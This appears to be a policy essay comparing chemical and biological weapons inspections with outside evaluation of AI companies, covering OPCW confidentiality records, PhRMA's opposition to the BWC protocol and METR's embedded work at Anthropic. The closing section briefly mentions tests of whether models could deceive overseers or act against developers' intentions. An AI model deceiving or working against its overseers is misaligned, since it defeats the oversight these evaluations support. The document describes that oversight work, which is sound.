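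The objection is right about new agents, but blinding is only part of the problem. The treaty bans any chemical meant for use as a weapon, yet inspectors at commercial plants take samples to look for listed chemicals. Even with a full spectrum, they would have to notice something odd by chance and then persuade the host to let them pursue it. They would probably have to rely more on unusual equipment or suspicious records than on samples to find a new agent.

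Some analysts proposed leaving instruments in plants permanently so that inspectors could visit less often. A team at the University of Hamburg built a device that could collect 1,200 samples over a year on a cassette tape, for inspectors to test later. The Office of Technology Assessment expected most American companies to detest continuous monitors in critical parts of a plant. It also noted that installing the monitors would require inspectors to learn more about a process than an ordinary visit would. The treaty requires monitoring instruments at Schedule 1 facilities but relies on visits at other commercial plants.

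### No compensation and no right to sue

If an inspector stole the secret of Hartwell's catalyst, the company could not claim compensation under the treaty. Under the OPCW's Confidentiality Annex, the organization is not liable for breaches by its staff, and the treaty also protects it from lawsuits. A commission considers confidentiality disputes, but only those involving both a member government and the OPCW. Hartwell would have to persuade its government to take up the case, and even then the Annex does not provide for payment.

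Hartwell could sue the inspector only if the Director-General first lifted the inspector's immunity, which he may do for a serious breach but does not have to. The 1989 draft would have made staff personally liable for breaking their secrecy agreements and warned them that the OPCW was likely to lift their immunity from private lawsuits. The negotiators left both provisions out of the final Annex.

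There was good reason to protect inspectors, because a government that was breaking the treaty could accuse an honest inspector of spying to intimidate the rest. The Office of Technology Assessment considered a rule that would require every treaty member to prosecute or extradite inspectors found guilty of leaking secrets, but it warned that aggressive enforcement could damage inspectors' morale.

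Hartwell would also struggle to prove the theft. Its only evidence might be that a foreign plant began selling cheaper thiodiglycol several months after the inspection. It would have to show that the competitor had not developed the catalyst independently or got it from one of Hartwell's employees. It would then have to identify which inspector took the secret and connect that person to the competitor. A civil court would require only that theft was more likely than not, but Hartwell might be unable to show even that. The chemical company Rohm and Haas spent more than five years investigating the theft of a secret formula for latex paint, which had ended up with an Australian competitor. Even if Hartwell won, the inspector might have no money. The competitor would be a better defendant, but Hartwell would still have to prove the theft.

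CMA thought there was "a reasonable likelihood" that the OPCW would keep companies' secrets. It was encouraged by the record of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants. As of 1993, no government or plant operator had complained that the agency had leaked a trade secret. That record is reassuring, though some victims might never have complained because theft is so hard to prove.

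Analysts suggested two ways to compensate companies for losses without a lawsuit against the OPCW. All the treaty's members could pay into an international fund that would cover most of each loss, which would give every government a reason to enforce the secrecy rules. The United States would have paid a large share, since it was expected to provide about a quarter of the OPCW's budget. Or American companies could insure one another through a common fund, but the Office of Technology Assessment thought they would refuse to pay for damage from inspections the government had imposed on them.

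### The American law of 1998

American companies therefore wanted Congress to add confidentiality protections that the treaty lacked. One of their worries was the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone, including a foreign competitor, request documents from the US government. The act already allowed agencies to withhold trade secrets, but a federal appeals court had ruled that they could not always withhold other information that a company considered confidential. The industry wanted all such information to be exempt.

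Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act in October 1998. The act exempts confidential business information from public requests if the government obtained it under the treaty, and defines such information broadly. Officials can still share the information with the OPCW, congressional committees and law enforcement agencies, and can release it if they decide the national interest requires it.

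The act also lets companies sue the US government for what international inspectors do. In a 1984 case brought by Monsanto, the Supreme Court ruled that trade secrets are property and that the Constitution protects them from seizure by the government. But lawyers disagreed about whether a theft by an international inspector counted as a seizure by the United States, and the government could usually claim immunity from such lawsuits. In such lawsuits, the act treats the inspectors' actions under the treaty as the government's own and removes the immunity. A company must give a year's notice before it sues, so that officials can first seek redress through diplomacy.

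Congress also made theft easier to prove. Once a company presents a plausible case that inspectors took or revealed its secret, the government has to disprove it. Among other things, the court must consider whether the technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection. The competitor's cheaper thiodiglycol would therefore be useful evidence for Hartwell, even if the company could not identify the thief. The Office of Technology Assessment had warned in 1993 that if companies had to prove too little, the government would end up insuring them against the loss of any trade secret, even one inspectors had never seen.

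## Whether the protections have held since 1997

By the end of August 2025, OPCW inspectors had made 4,891 visits to industrial sites in more than 80 countries, according to *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2025), an OPCW background paper for a United Nations conference. No company or government is publicly known to have accused them of taking a trade secret. But stolen know-how is hard to trace, and inspectors have seen much less of the industry than companies feared in the 1990s.

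### How often inspectors come

In its annual report for 2024, the OPCW (2025) counts 5,072 sites that are subject to inspection. It carried out 200 industry inspections that year. The table below breaks these figures down by type of plant and shows how long an average site would go between visits at that rate.

| Type of plant | Sites liable to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Share inspected | Average wait between visits | Inspector-days per visit |
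|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 2.5 years | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18% | 5.5 years | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 3% | 37 years | 10 |
| Other chemical production facilities | 4,441 | 137 | 3% | 32 years | 8 |
| All | 5,072 | 200 | 4% | 25 years | 11 |

More than two-thirds of the visits went to plants that make unlisted chemicals. Such a specialty firm can expect a one-day visit about once in a generation. The wait is longer in countries with many plants, because the treaty limits how many visits each country can receive in a year.

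The OPCW made 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019. The number fell to about 80 a year in 2020 and 2021, during the pandemic, and has not fully recovered. The budget provides for a return to 241 in 2027, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties*.

American companies have received fewer inspections than their government predicted. In 1997 the Commerce Department expected about 40 a year, but there were about ten a year in the decade after Congress passed the law that implemented the treaty. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security celebrated the hundredth inspection in November 2008.

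Inspectors also seldom take and analyze samples, the method that reveals most about a company's chemistry. Between 2015 and 2024 they did so in 55 of 1,923 industry inspections, or just under 3 percent. They rely mainly on looking at equipment and reading records.

None of the 200 inspections in 2024 left a recorded uncertainty about whether the plant was complying. Eleven raised issues that needed further attention, and in 108 the inspectors recommended adding information to the declaration. Three inspections of plants making unlisted chemicals turned out to be unnecessary, because errors in the declarations had made the plants appear subject to inspection.

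### Disputes and complaints

The OPCW's commission for confidentiality disputes has 20 members, including diplomats, technicians and international lawyers. The OPCW (2016) said that nobody had called on the commission since its creation in 1997. The members meet every year and practice on invented cases. In May 2024 they rehearsed conciliation and arbitration, according to OPCW deputy director-general Odette Melono's *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2024). Melono called the commission well equipped to do its job "if called upon," which suggests that it had still not heard a real dispute.

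The commission has had no cases, but this is weak evidence that companies have lost nothing, because a company cannot bring a dispute to the commission without its government's help.

When the Bureau of Industry and Security marked its hundredth inspection, it said there had been "no reported loss" of proprietary or confidential business information (BIS, 2008). The Bureau was praising its own work, but a company with a serious grievance could have contradicted it. American companies had more reason than most to speak up, because a 1998 law lets them sue their own government.

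The industry gave a similar account the same year. The International Council of Chemical Associations (ICCA) represents national and regional associations whose members make about 80 percent of the world's chemicals. In *The role of industry in the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a paper for the treaty's 2008 review, ICCA said that "no major issues" had arisen over the OPCW's protection of confidential business information, which doesn't rule out minor ones.

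### How much the lack of complaints proves

If each inspection had a 1 in 1,630 chance of leading to a public complaint about a stolen secret, the chance of completing 4,891 inspections without a complaint would be only about 5 percent. The true rate of complaints is therefore probably lower, which gives a rough limit on how common thefts could be.

The rate of theft could be much higher, because victims may never discover a theft or may be unable to prove it. If only one theft in ten led to a public complaint, the record would be consistent with about 30 thefts since 1997, or one in every 163 inspections. If only one in a hundred did, there could have been about 300. Nobody knows what share of thefts leads to complaints, so the record rules out frequent, obvious theft but not occasional theft that nobody noticed.

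The American record is too short to show by itself whether the protections have held. A hundred inspections without a complaint are compatible with a theft rate of up to 3 percent, even if every victim would have complained. At the 1992 survey's average loss of $14.4 million, a 3 percent risk would mean an expected loss of $432,000 per inspection, which is four times what the most expensive of the first American inspections cost its host.

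The low number of visits also makes the protections hard to judge. A plant that sees inspectors for one day in 32 years, and almost never gives them a sample, has few chances to lose secrets. The good record may be due as much to the limits on inspection as to the secrecy rules. Schedule 2 plants are a better test because inspectors return every few years and can stay for four days, but they accounted for only about a fifth of visits in 2024.

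### The nuclear inspectors' record

CMA faced the same problem of evidence in 1993, when it was reassured by the lack of complaints against the International Atomic Energy Agency. Despite that record, governments evidently still thought strict protections were necessary. In 1997 they agreed on the Additional Protocol, a model for wider nuclear inspections. It requires the agency to keep a "stringent regime" for protecting commercial and industrial secrets, and allows managed access for the same purpose.

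The best-known accusations against the International Atomic Energy Agency since 1997 have concerned national security, not manufacturers' secrets. After assassins killed several Iranian nuclear scientists, Iran suggested in 2012 that the agency had leaked information about them. Later that year, hackers published the contact details of experts who worked with the agency, which acknowledged that the information came from one of its old servers.

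In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist at a Dutch engineering firm, took designs for uranium centrifuges and used them to build Pakistan's enrichment program. This was the most damaging known theft of commercial nuclear technology, and no inspectors were involved. It supports the Office of Technology Assessment's view that an employee is an easier source of secrets than an inspector.

Nuclear inspections are an imperfect guide to chemical ones, however. Much of a nuclear inspector's work is counting, measuring and sealing uranium and plutonium, and he or she can confirm that no fuel is missing from a reactor without learning much that a competitor would want. At a chemical plant, inspectors compare raw materials with output, which can reveal how efficient the process is.

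### Leaks and attacks on the OPCW's computers

The OPCW has failed to keep some of its own information confidential. In May 2019 an internal engineering assessment appeared on the website of a group of academics who doubted the official account of the war in Syria. The assessment dealt with two gas cylinders found in Douma, near Damascus, after an attack in April 2018 that killed more than 40 people. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) examined how the document was leaked. Investigators concluded that two former employees had leaked confidential information, according to Reuters' *Chemical weapons agency employees leaked information, inquiry finds*.

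The OPCW identified the two only as inspectors A and B. According to the Daily Herald, Director-General Fernando Arias said they could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. Their dispute was over Syria, and they did not sell a company's process to a rival, but they broke the promise of secrecy that everyone at the OPCW makes.

A member government has also ignored the rules. In 2018 a Swiss laboratory analyzed samples for the OPCW after the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in England. Russia secretly obtained the laboratory's confidential report, and its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, quoted it at a news conference, according to *Denying the Obvious*, an online account of the disputes over Syria. Companies also depend on governments to follow the rules, because member governments receive parts of one another's declarations. Most lapses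 are probably less deliberate. The OPCW recorded 25 errors by governments in handling confidential information in 2023 and 10 in 2024, and noted that the drop followed training for national officials.

The most serious known attempt on the organization's computers also came in 2018. The Dutch government announced in October that it had caught and expelled four Russian military intelligence officers in April. They had parked a rented car at the hotel next to the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague, with equipment in the trunk for breaking into the organization's wireless network. The OPCW was working on the Skripal poisoning and the Douma attack at the time, so the officers were probably after its files on those cases.

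Companies still have reason to worry about such attacks, because a hacker who got into the right part of the network could read declarations from thousands of plants, whereas an inspector sees one at a time. But declarations do not cover reaction conditions, so the most valuable secrets would be safe if they had never left the plant. The locked cabinets that companies tried out in the trial inspections have therefore proved useful against hacking, a threat few people had in mind in 1989.

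The attacks continued in 2024, when the OPCW recorded a high volume of malicious software and phishing. Some attacks were sophisticated and targeted particular staff members. That December, the OPCW moved its critical data to a new internal network, Citadel. It also tightened control over the accounts with the widest access.

Plants have also become more computerized, which makes some of the old precautions less useful. In 1990 a company could tape over a temperature gauge. By 2008, according to ICCA, most companies ran their reactions from a central control room whose screens showed time, temperature and pressure together. ICCA noted that engineers had designed these systems to display sensitive data, not to conceal it. The systems' electronic records may also be the only proof of what a plant has made, so a company cannot simply switch the screens off.

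### What industry has said since

Industry associations have kept supporting the treaty. In late 2016 Cal Dooley, the head of CMA's successor, the American Chemistry Council, told the OPCW's members that support for the treaty was a condition of belonging to ICCA (*ICCA and the Chemical Weapons Convention*). Two years later René van Sloten told them on ICCA's behalf that routine inspections had proved "effective and efficient" (*Statement by René van Sloten on behalf of Marco Mensink*, 2018). ICCA is not a neutral source, since its members must support the treaty, but they could have dropped that condition if inspections had exposed their valuable secrets.

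The associations complain more about uneven rules than about spying. In 2008 ICCA said that over half of the treaty's members had not passed the laws it requires, and that some plants therefore remained undeclared. Companies in countries that enforce the treaty face requirements that their competitors elsewhere do not. Van Sloten was still making this complaint ten years later.

Many products, for example, contain a listed chemical mixed with other substances, and each government decides how concentrated the chemical must be before the rules apply. *Presentation of Neil Harvey, Cefic and ICCA, at OPCW NGO Forum* gave the range of these thresholds in 2008 as zero to 80 percent. A blend containing 25 percent of a listed chemical could therefore require paperwork in one country and none in another. Partly for this reason, exporting and importing governments often report different figures for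 the same trade. In 2024 the OPCW found discrepancies in 567 of the 807 transfers above the reporting threshold.

Reporting affects many more firms than inspection does. In Britain, officials contact about 350 organizations for data each year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

The associations have also resisted extending the system. In 2018 van Sloten objected to proposals to cover more mixtures and chemicals made by biological processes, which would have added thousands of plants. He argued that there were no objective criteria for how easily a plant could switch to making weapons, and that no site was inherently more relevant than another. The industry had been more open to broad inspections before they began. In 1991 it had wanted to select plants by how easily they could switch, and in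 2008 ICCA had asked the OPCW to choose sites according to risk.

### The unused challenge inspection

No government had requested a challenge inspection by October 2025, according to the OPCW, which practices them in training exercises. Companies have therefore never faced a real challenge inspection, which could reach an undeclared site, and nobody has tested managed access in a country formally accused of violating the convention.

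The treaty's members have had reason to request a challenge inspection. Syria joined in 2013 and declared a chemical weapons program, but the OPCW could never confirm that the declaration was complete. It later documented many chemical attacks there and found Syrian forces responsible for some of them. Its members relied on special investigation teams instead of a challenge inspection, and from 2019 Syria refused to deal with the team trying to identify the attackers.

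Routine inspections are a poor substitute for challenge inspections because they cover only the sites a government declares. Van Sloten acknowledged this and said that undeclared plants deserved special attention. In 2008 ICCA went further, saying that industry had "always understood" routine inspections as a way to build confidence rather than to detect violations. It wanted governments to pursue suspected cheating through challenge inspections and to leave routine ones as they were. That position fits the treaty's design, but it spares companies more intrusive routine visits while challenge inspections go unused.

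## Drug companies and the failed inspection protocol for biological weapons

The American drug industry objected to routine inspections far more strongly than the chemical industry did. In the 1990s its main trade association, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), wanted international inspectors to enter its members' plants only to investigate an alleged violation. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the treaty at issue, has banned germ and toxin weapons since 1975 but provides for no inspections. From 1995 to 2001 its member countries negotiated a protocol, or supplementary agreement, that would have added inspections. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft.

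PhRMA had no general objection to arms inspections. In 1997 it and the Biotechnology Industry Organization supported ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to a White House fact sheet on the Federation of American Scientists' website. Companies make most drugs by chemical synthesis, so many drug plants count as makers of unlisted organic chemicals and must file declarations under the treaty. Barbara Rosenberg, who chaired the Federation's working group on biological weapons, pointed this out in *US Policy and the BWC Protocol* (2001).

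### What the draft would have required

A country needs tons of mustard gas or sarin for a useful arsenal, but only a few kilograms of dried anthrax bacteria. A 50-liter fermenter could produce a deadly arsenal within weeks, according to *Strengthening the BWC* (Tucker 1998). The same equipment makes vaccines, antibiotics, beer and yogurt. Unlike the chemical treaty, the protocol therefore could not rely on tonnage to decide which plants to cover.

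They planned instead to have governments declare the sites most useful to a weapons program, such as biodefense laboratories and vaccine plants. Inspectors would visit some of these sites at random and could make other visits to clear up questions about a declaration. If one government accused another of a violation, inspectors could investigate any site, declared or not.

Western countries disagreed about random visits. Most European governments, along with Canada, Australia, New Zealand and South Africa, thought such visits would keep declarations accurate and deter cheating. The United States and Japan opposed them. Sweden proposed 50 visits a year, ten for each of five regional groups. Nonaligned countries wanted to allocate visits by the number of sites each country declared, which would have sent most inspectors to the West.

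On 30 March 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, presented a compromise text (Rissanen 2001, *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining*). The table below compares the text with PhRMA's position.

| Issue | PhRMA's position | Chairman's text |
|---|---|---|
| Annual declarations | Acceptable without confidential information | Required, but with little about drug plants other than vaccine makers |
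| Random visits | Opposed | Required, with two weeks' notice and no sampling; drug plants exempt unless they make vaccines |
| Visits to clarify a declaration | Opposed | Voluntary at first, but the protocol's Executive Council could make them mandatory |
| Investigations of alleged violations | Acceptable if three-quarters of the Council approved | Half of the Council members voting had to approve |
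| Control of access during visits | The site's managers | The host government |

Random visits would have been rare. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, assumed that governments would declare 2,500 sites worldwide and estimated that inspectors would visit 3.6 percent of them each year. That is about 90 visits a year, or one every 28 years for an average site. The OPCW today inspects the average plant that makes unlisted chemicals about as often.

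### What PhRMA would accept

PhRMA's executive committee endorsed the BWC's goals in May 1996 and said that a protocol could help reduce the threat. But in a white paper setting out its terms, the association argued that visits to declared plants would probably catch nobody, but would cost money, expose secrets and attract bad publicity. It would accept investigations only where there was "probable cause" to suspect a violation, and it assumed this would never happen at a legitimate company.

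The white paper also said that the company should have the final say on what was confidential. Chemical manufacturers never won that right, because their treaty leaves such decisions to governments. PhRMA was still asking for it in August 2000, when members of its BWC committee wrote an article with arms control experts from the Federation of American Scientists. In *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*, Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues proposed a US law that would let site managers, not officials, decide what inspectors saw. Companies would also approve the declarations about their plants and comment on proposed inspectors. The two sides agreed that such a law would increase the industry's support for a protocol, but still disagreed about visits that were not prompted by an accusation.

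European drug companies faced a different political situation, because their governments were leading the campaign for random visits. In May 1998 Britain and the European Commission held a seminar for the industry, where Austrian and British officials said that each European Union country would probably have to declare tens of sites rather than hundreds. Surveys by Canada, Italy and the Nordic countries produced similar numbers.

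### Living secrets

PhRMA argued that its members had much more to lose than makers of bulk chemicals. Drug companies spend millions of dollars developing each new medicine, the microbes that produce it and the manufacturing process. Tucker gives the example of the microbe engineered to make human insulin. The microbe's DNA sequences had been valued at more than $1 billion.

Roger Majak of the Commerce Department compared the chemical and biological industries at a hearing in September 2000, recorded in the House Committee on Government Reform's *The Biological Weapon Convention* (2001). He said that a chemical company's secret is often a particular catalyst or technique, which the company can withhold fairly easily. Biological companies have published far less about their methods than chemical companies have, and their secrets can lie in the genes of a living organism. An inspector who took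 a sample could grow as much of it as a competitor wanted. Majak concluded that sampling at biological plants was "out of the question."

He also thought that comparing raw materials with output would not work, because microbes multiply and a company can start a large batch from a tiny quantity. That objection was too sweeping. United Nations inspectors in Iraq checked records and found that the country could not account for 17 tons of imported nutrients for growing bacteria, which was strong circumstantial evidence of weapons production.

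Even harmless-looking facts could be valuable. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that a plant's total capacity could reveal the size of a drug's market and its likely profit, and that the equipment's layout could reveal why production was efficient. A company can cover a gauge, but it would have trouble hiding the size of its fermenters from an inspector inside the plant.

Companies also worried about their reputations. The signs of biological weapons work are ambiguous, so Majak thought false alarms were much more likely at drug plants than at chemical plants. PhRMA's Gillian Woollett argued that an unfounded allegation could seriously damage a drug company. The association also feared that hostile governments would request visits to harass or spy on American firms.

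### Few trials

The chemical industry had tested similar fears in trial inspections, but the American drug industry had little such experience. In October 1995 the Defense Department held a trial visit at a vaccine plant in the United States. Susan Koch, a department official, told the House hearing only that the visit had underlined the "unique challenges" of the technology. Canada held a practice visit at a defense research establishment, according to a list of papers by the BWC Ad Hoc Group, which negotiated the protocol.

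Congress called for more trials in 1999. By September 2000 the Commerce Department had nearly arranged one at a private site, but the owner sold the business and the new owners were less willing. Majak did not expect results in time for the next round of talks. The negotiators therefore had little evidence of what a visitor could learn at a working drug plant. A realistic trial might not have reassured companies, since Monsanto's engineer had learned valuable secrets in the spying test at Luling. But it would have shown them which precautions they needed.

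The early chemical inspections were encouraging. The General Accounting Office examined the experience of seven American companies. All were satisfied that they had protected their secrets, and none thought it had suffered bad publicity. Inspectors sometimes asked for more than the treaty allowed, and American officials helped companies offer less revealing alternatives. But these companies could cover or remove most of what they wanted to hide, and none had to protect a valuable microbe.

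### The American rejection

The US government was divided over the protocol from the start. The Defense, Energy and Commerce departments wanted limited inspections, while the staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president, wanted more intrusive ones. Their dispute left American negotiators without a clear position for three years. In January 1998 the Clinton administration settled on a compromise that ruled out random visits but accepted visits to clarify declarations. It also required a majority of the Executive Council to approve any investigation of an alleged violation.

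PhRMA had thus won several of its main points, though it disliked the clarification visits. It is hard to say how much PhRMA's own efforts contributed, because the Defense and Energy departments wanted similar limits to protect military secrets.

At the September 2000 hearing, Mahley said the protocol the United States was seeking would bring a net benefit because it would make a secret program harder and more expensive to run, even though it could not reliably catch violators. The subcommittee's chairman, Christopher Shays, summed this up as "it won't do much, but it's better than nothing," and Mahley nodded.

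Ten months later, under President George W. Bush, Mahley announced that the United States could not support the chairman's text even with changes. He gave the reasons in a *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001):

- **Detection.** Thousands or even tens of thousands of American sites could be relevant to the treaty, and their number and locations kept changing. Inspectors would see a small sample of them, mostly in countries unlikely to be making weapons. Even the most intrusive visits imaginable would not produce reliable information.
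- **Biodefense.** The United States had the largest program for defending against biological weapons. Declarations and visits could expose sensitive work.
- **Trade secrets.** The protections in the draft were not strong enough, and a company that used them extensively might look as though it had something to hide.
- **Export controls.** Some countries wanted existing controls on biological materials and equipment to end for the protocol's members.

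Trade secrets were a real concern, but they were probably not the main reason the United States rejected the protocol. By 2001 the chairman had exempted most drug plants from random visits and ruled out sampling during those visits. If industry's objections had been the main obstacle, American negotiators could have asked for the remaining protections industry wanted. Mahley instead said that no modification would make the protocol achieve its aims. PhRMA had opposed random visits since 1996, so its position cannot explain why the government's judgment changed between 2000 and 2001.

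Mahley's verdict changed partly because the protocol he had judged favorably in 2000 did not include random visits, while the chairman's text did. But his argument that inspections could not produce useful information applied equally to the clarification visits his own government had proposed.

Protecting biodefense work seems to have mattered more than protecting trade secrets. According to Rosenberg, American objections had centered for years on which biodefense sites governments would have to declare, and the United States did not object to declaring private production plants until 2001. Mahley had told Congress that the United States probably accounted for more than half of the world's spending on biodefense. Koch feared that inspections would reveal gaps in American defenses, but she had also testified that inspectors had carried out 270 activities at Defense Department sites under the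 chemical treaty with no known loss of sensitive information.

Pearson and colleagues dispute the U.S. government's account of its doubts about the protocol. Mahley said that the United States had voiced these doubts since 1995, but in 1994 it had proposed a mandate for the talks that included short-notice visits and covered commercial sites. It later submitted only 16 of the more than 450 working papers, while Britain submitted 44. Pearson and colleagues also argue that Mahley judged the draft protocol by the wrong standard, since it was meant to build confidence among members rather than to uncover every secret program.

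Drug companies probably influenced the draft's contents more than its rejection. Their opposition also left the protocol without a powerful domestic supporter. The chemical industry had helped get the Chemical Weapons Convention through the Senate in 1997, and in 1998 Tucker warned that the Senate could reject a biological protocol because of the poor relationship between PhRMA and the White House.

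More than 50 of the roughly 55 countries in the talks had backed the chairman's text as the basis for an agreement. Some wanted to adopt it without the United States, according to NTI, an American nonproliferation group. Tóth decided against this because the United States had one of the world's largest biotechnology industries. The talks might have failed anyway, since the United States would not give up its export controls and other governments still demanded that it do so.

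### Why the two industries acted differently

The most obvious difference between the two industries is the value of their secrets. Most of PhRMA's leading members depended on processes they had developed themselves, so they resembled Dixie Chemical more than the bulk producers that backed the chemical treaty, though they were far larger than Dixie. This explains why drug companies fought hard over sampling and access, but not fully why PhRMA also rejected visits without sampling. It objected to those visits partly because it thought inspectors would find nothing.

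The lack of clear quantity thresholds like those in the chemical treaty made that objection more persuasive. Iraq's biological weapons program had used mainly 50-liter fermenters, and a rule covering every site with a fermenter that size would have included thousands of American sites. Operators could also sterilize a modern plant within hours. Industry officials told Seachrist, a reporter for BioWorld, that a cheat with advance notice could flush the system with bleach. The companies would therefore have taken a risk for a doubtful benefit. But the European surveys suggest that governments could have kept the list short by choosing sites according to their activities.

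Tucker puts more weight on timing. American negotiators had invited CMA to advise them in 1978, early in the chemical talks. The Clinton administration did not consult PhRMA while developing its January 1998 position, although PhRMA had asked for a "full partner" role. Governments also knew less about the drug industry. Mathews (2000) noted that only a few had surveyed their biotechnology and drug companies for the talks, whereas surveys of the chemical industry had helped to shape the Chemical Weapons Convention.

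Earlier consultation might have softened PhRMA's position. CMA opposed wider inspections in 1987 but proposed them in 1991, after years of meetings and several trials. However, PhRMA had rejected routine visits almost two years before the White House left it out, so being left out cannot have caused its opposition. By 2000 officials were in close contact with the industry, but PhRMA still declined an invitation to testify at the House hearing.

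The government's attitude probably mattered most. Rosenberg credits the first President Bush with overriding his agencies to complete the chemical treaty. Chemical companies expected an agreement and had good reason to influence its terms. Drug companies were dealing with a government that doubted the protocol's value, so they could oppose parts of it without much fear that it would go ahead anyway. They also had little to lose from staying out, because the chairman's text contained only suggested guidelines on exports, whereas the chemical treaty restricted trade with non-members.

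The industries' reputations also led them to opposite positions on inspections. Chemical manufacturers needed to repair a reputation damaged by Agent Orange and napalm. Drug companies had no comparable link with weapons and saw inspections mainly as a source of false accusations. Majak argued that a protocol could benefit them by confirming that their plants were not involved in weapons work, especially after a suspicious outbreak of disease, but that benefit was hypothetical.

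### Could the secrecy problem have been solved?

Rosenberg thought that the chairman's text had already solved the problem. The draft had all the protections of the chemical treaty. It also let the host control access and banned sampling during ordinary visits, so an inspector could not take a microbe away and copy it. Pearson and colleagues added that opponents of the chemical treaty had also predicted harm to innocent companies, but none had occurred.

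These protections weakened the inspections, because inspectors who cannot take samples or choose where to go are less likely to find a weapons program. Rosenberg acknowledged that the text was weak and blamed American demands for most of its weaknesses. The United States had asked for limits on inspections and then rejected the protocol partly because the inspections would reveal too little.

She answered that even limited visits could deter cheating, drawing on an argument by Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director of the CIA. He argued that a government that wants to make biological weapons would prefer to hide the work inside a legitimate plant. If inspectors might visit that plant, the government would have to risk discovery or move the work to a secret site. Failing to declare such a site would itself break the protocol, so any evidence that it existed would justify further questions.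 This argument is persuasive for vaccine plants but weaker for other drug plants, because the text exempted them from random visits and a government could have moved its program into one.

Some groups of industry experts also challenged the view that inspectors could not do useful work without taking secrets, according to a 2004 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. CSIS then brought together more than a dozen senior scientists and managers from American drug and biotechnology companies to write detailed plans for trial inspections. The BWC still has no inspectors, but its members have returned to the subject. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) includes compliance and verification among the measures under discussion.

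## What AI companies have accepted and resisted

In October 2026, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, were working in the offices of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. No law required Anthropic to let them in. In the 1990s, PhRMA, the American drug industry's association, had rejected routine visits of any kind, so Anthropic had already accepted more than the drug companies did. But Anthropic chose its visitors and could ask them to leave.

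### From testing models to working inside companies

Since launching GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has let outside groups test early versions of its models before release. For GPT-5, it arranged tests of whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive the people overseeing it, help plan laboratory work or carry out cyberattacks. Evaluators can learn a lot about a model from such tests but very little about the company's operations, much as a chemist who receives a sample by mail can learn very little about the plant it came from.

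Anthropic has also given American and British government testers ongoing access to examine its systems. British officials therefore already test an American company's models, but they do so at the company's invitation and have no treaty right to.

METR examined the companies more closely in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR wanted to know whether the companies' internal AI agents might act against their developers' intentions. Neither xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, nor any Chinese developer took part, though that does not mean they refused.

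In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei said Anthropic would do this whatever its competitors did. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that such "embedded" evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about its release and talk directly to staff.

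Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR's team had begun work. Anthropic was also using SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and had started talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. The evaluators would see this material and give the public their conclusions.

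Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report it, or how to pay for them. Its own arrangements differ widely. METR takes no money from Anthropic, whereas Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the companies they evaluate, but Accenture's billion-dollar partnership still gives it more reason than METR to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

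OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the group to delay publication.

Anthropic signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The White House's task force on superintelligence then gave the leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A company that hires its own auditor can still choose who inspects it, which no chemical manufacturer can do under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

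### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their combined time equaled about two and a half full-time staff. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the company's own use of AI. Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

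That is nearly 140 working days at five days a week. The average OPCW visit to a Schedule 2 chemical plant in 2024 took 18 inspector-days, so METR spent more than seven times as long at Anthropic.

METR tried to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

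Readers can check little of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to redact any information that was not already public, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. The chemical companies had also worried about competitors.

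METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to read it. Outside experts, who could not see the evidence, might have read it differently.

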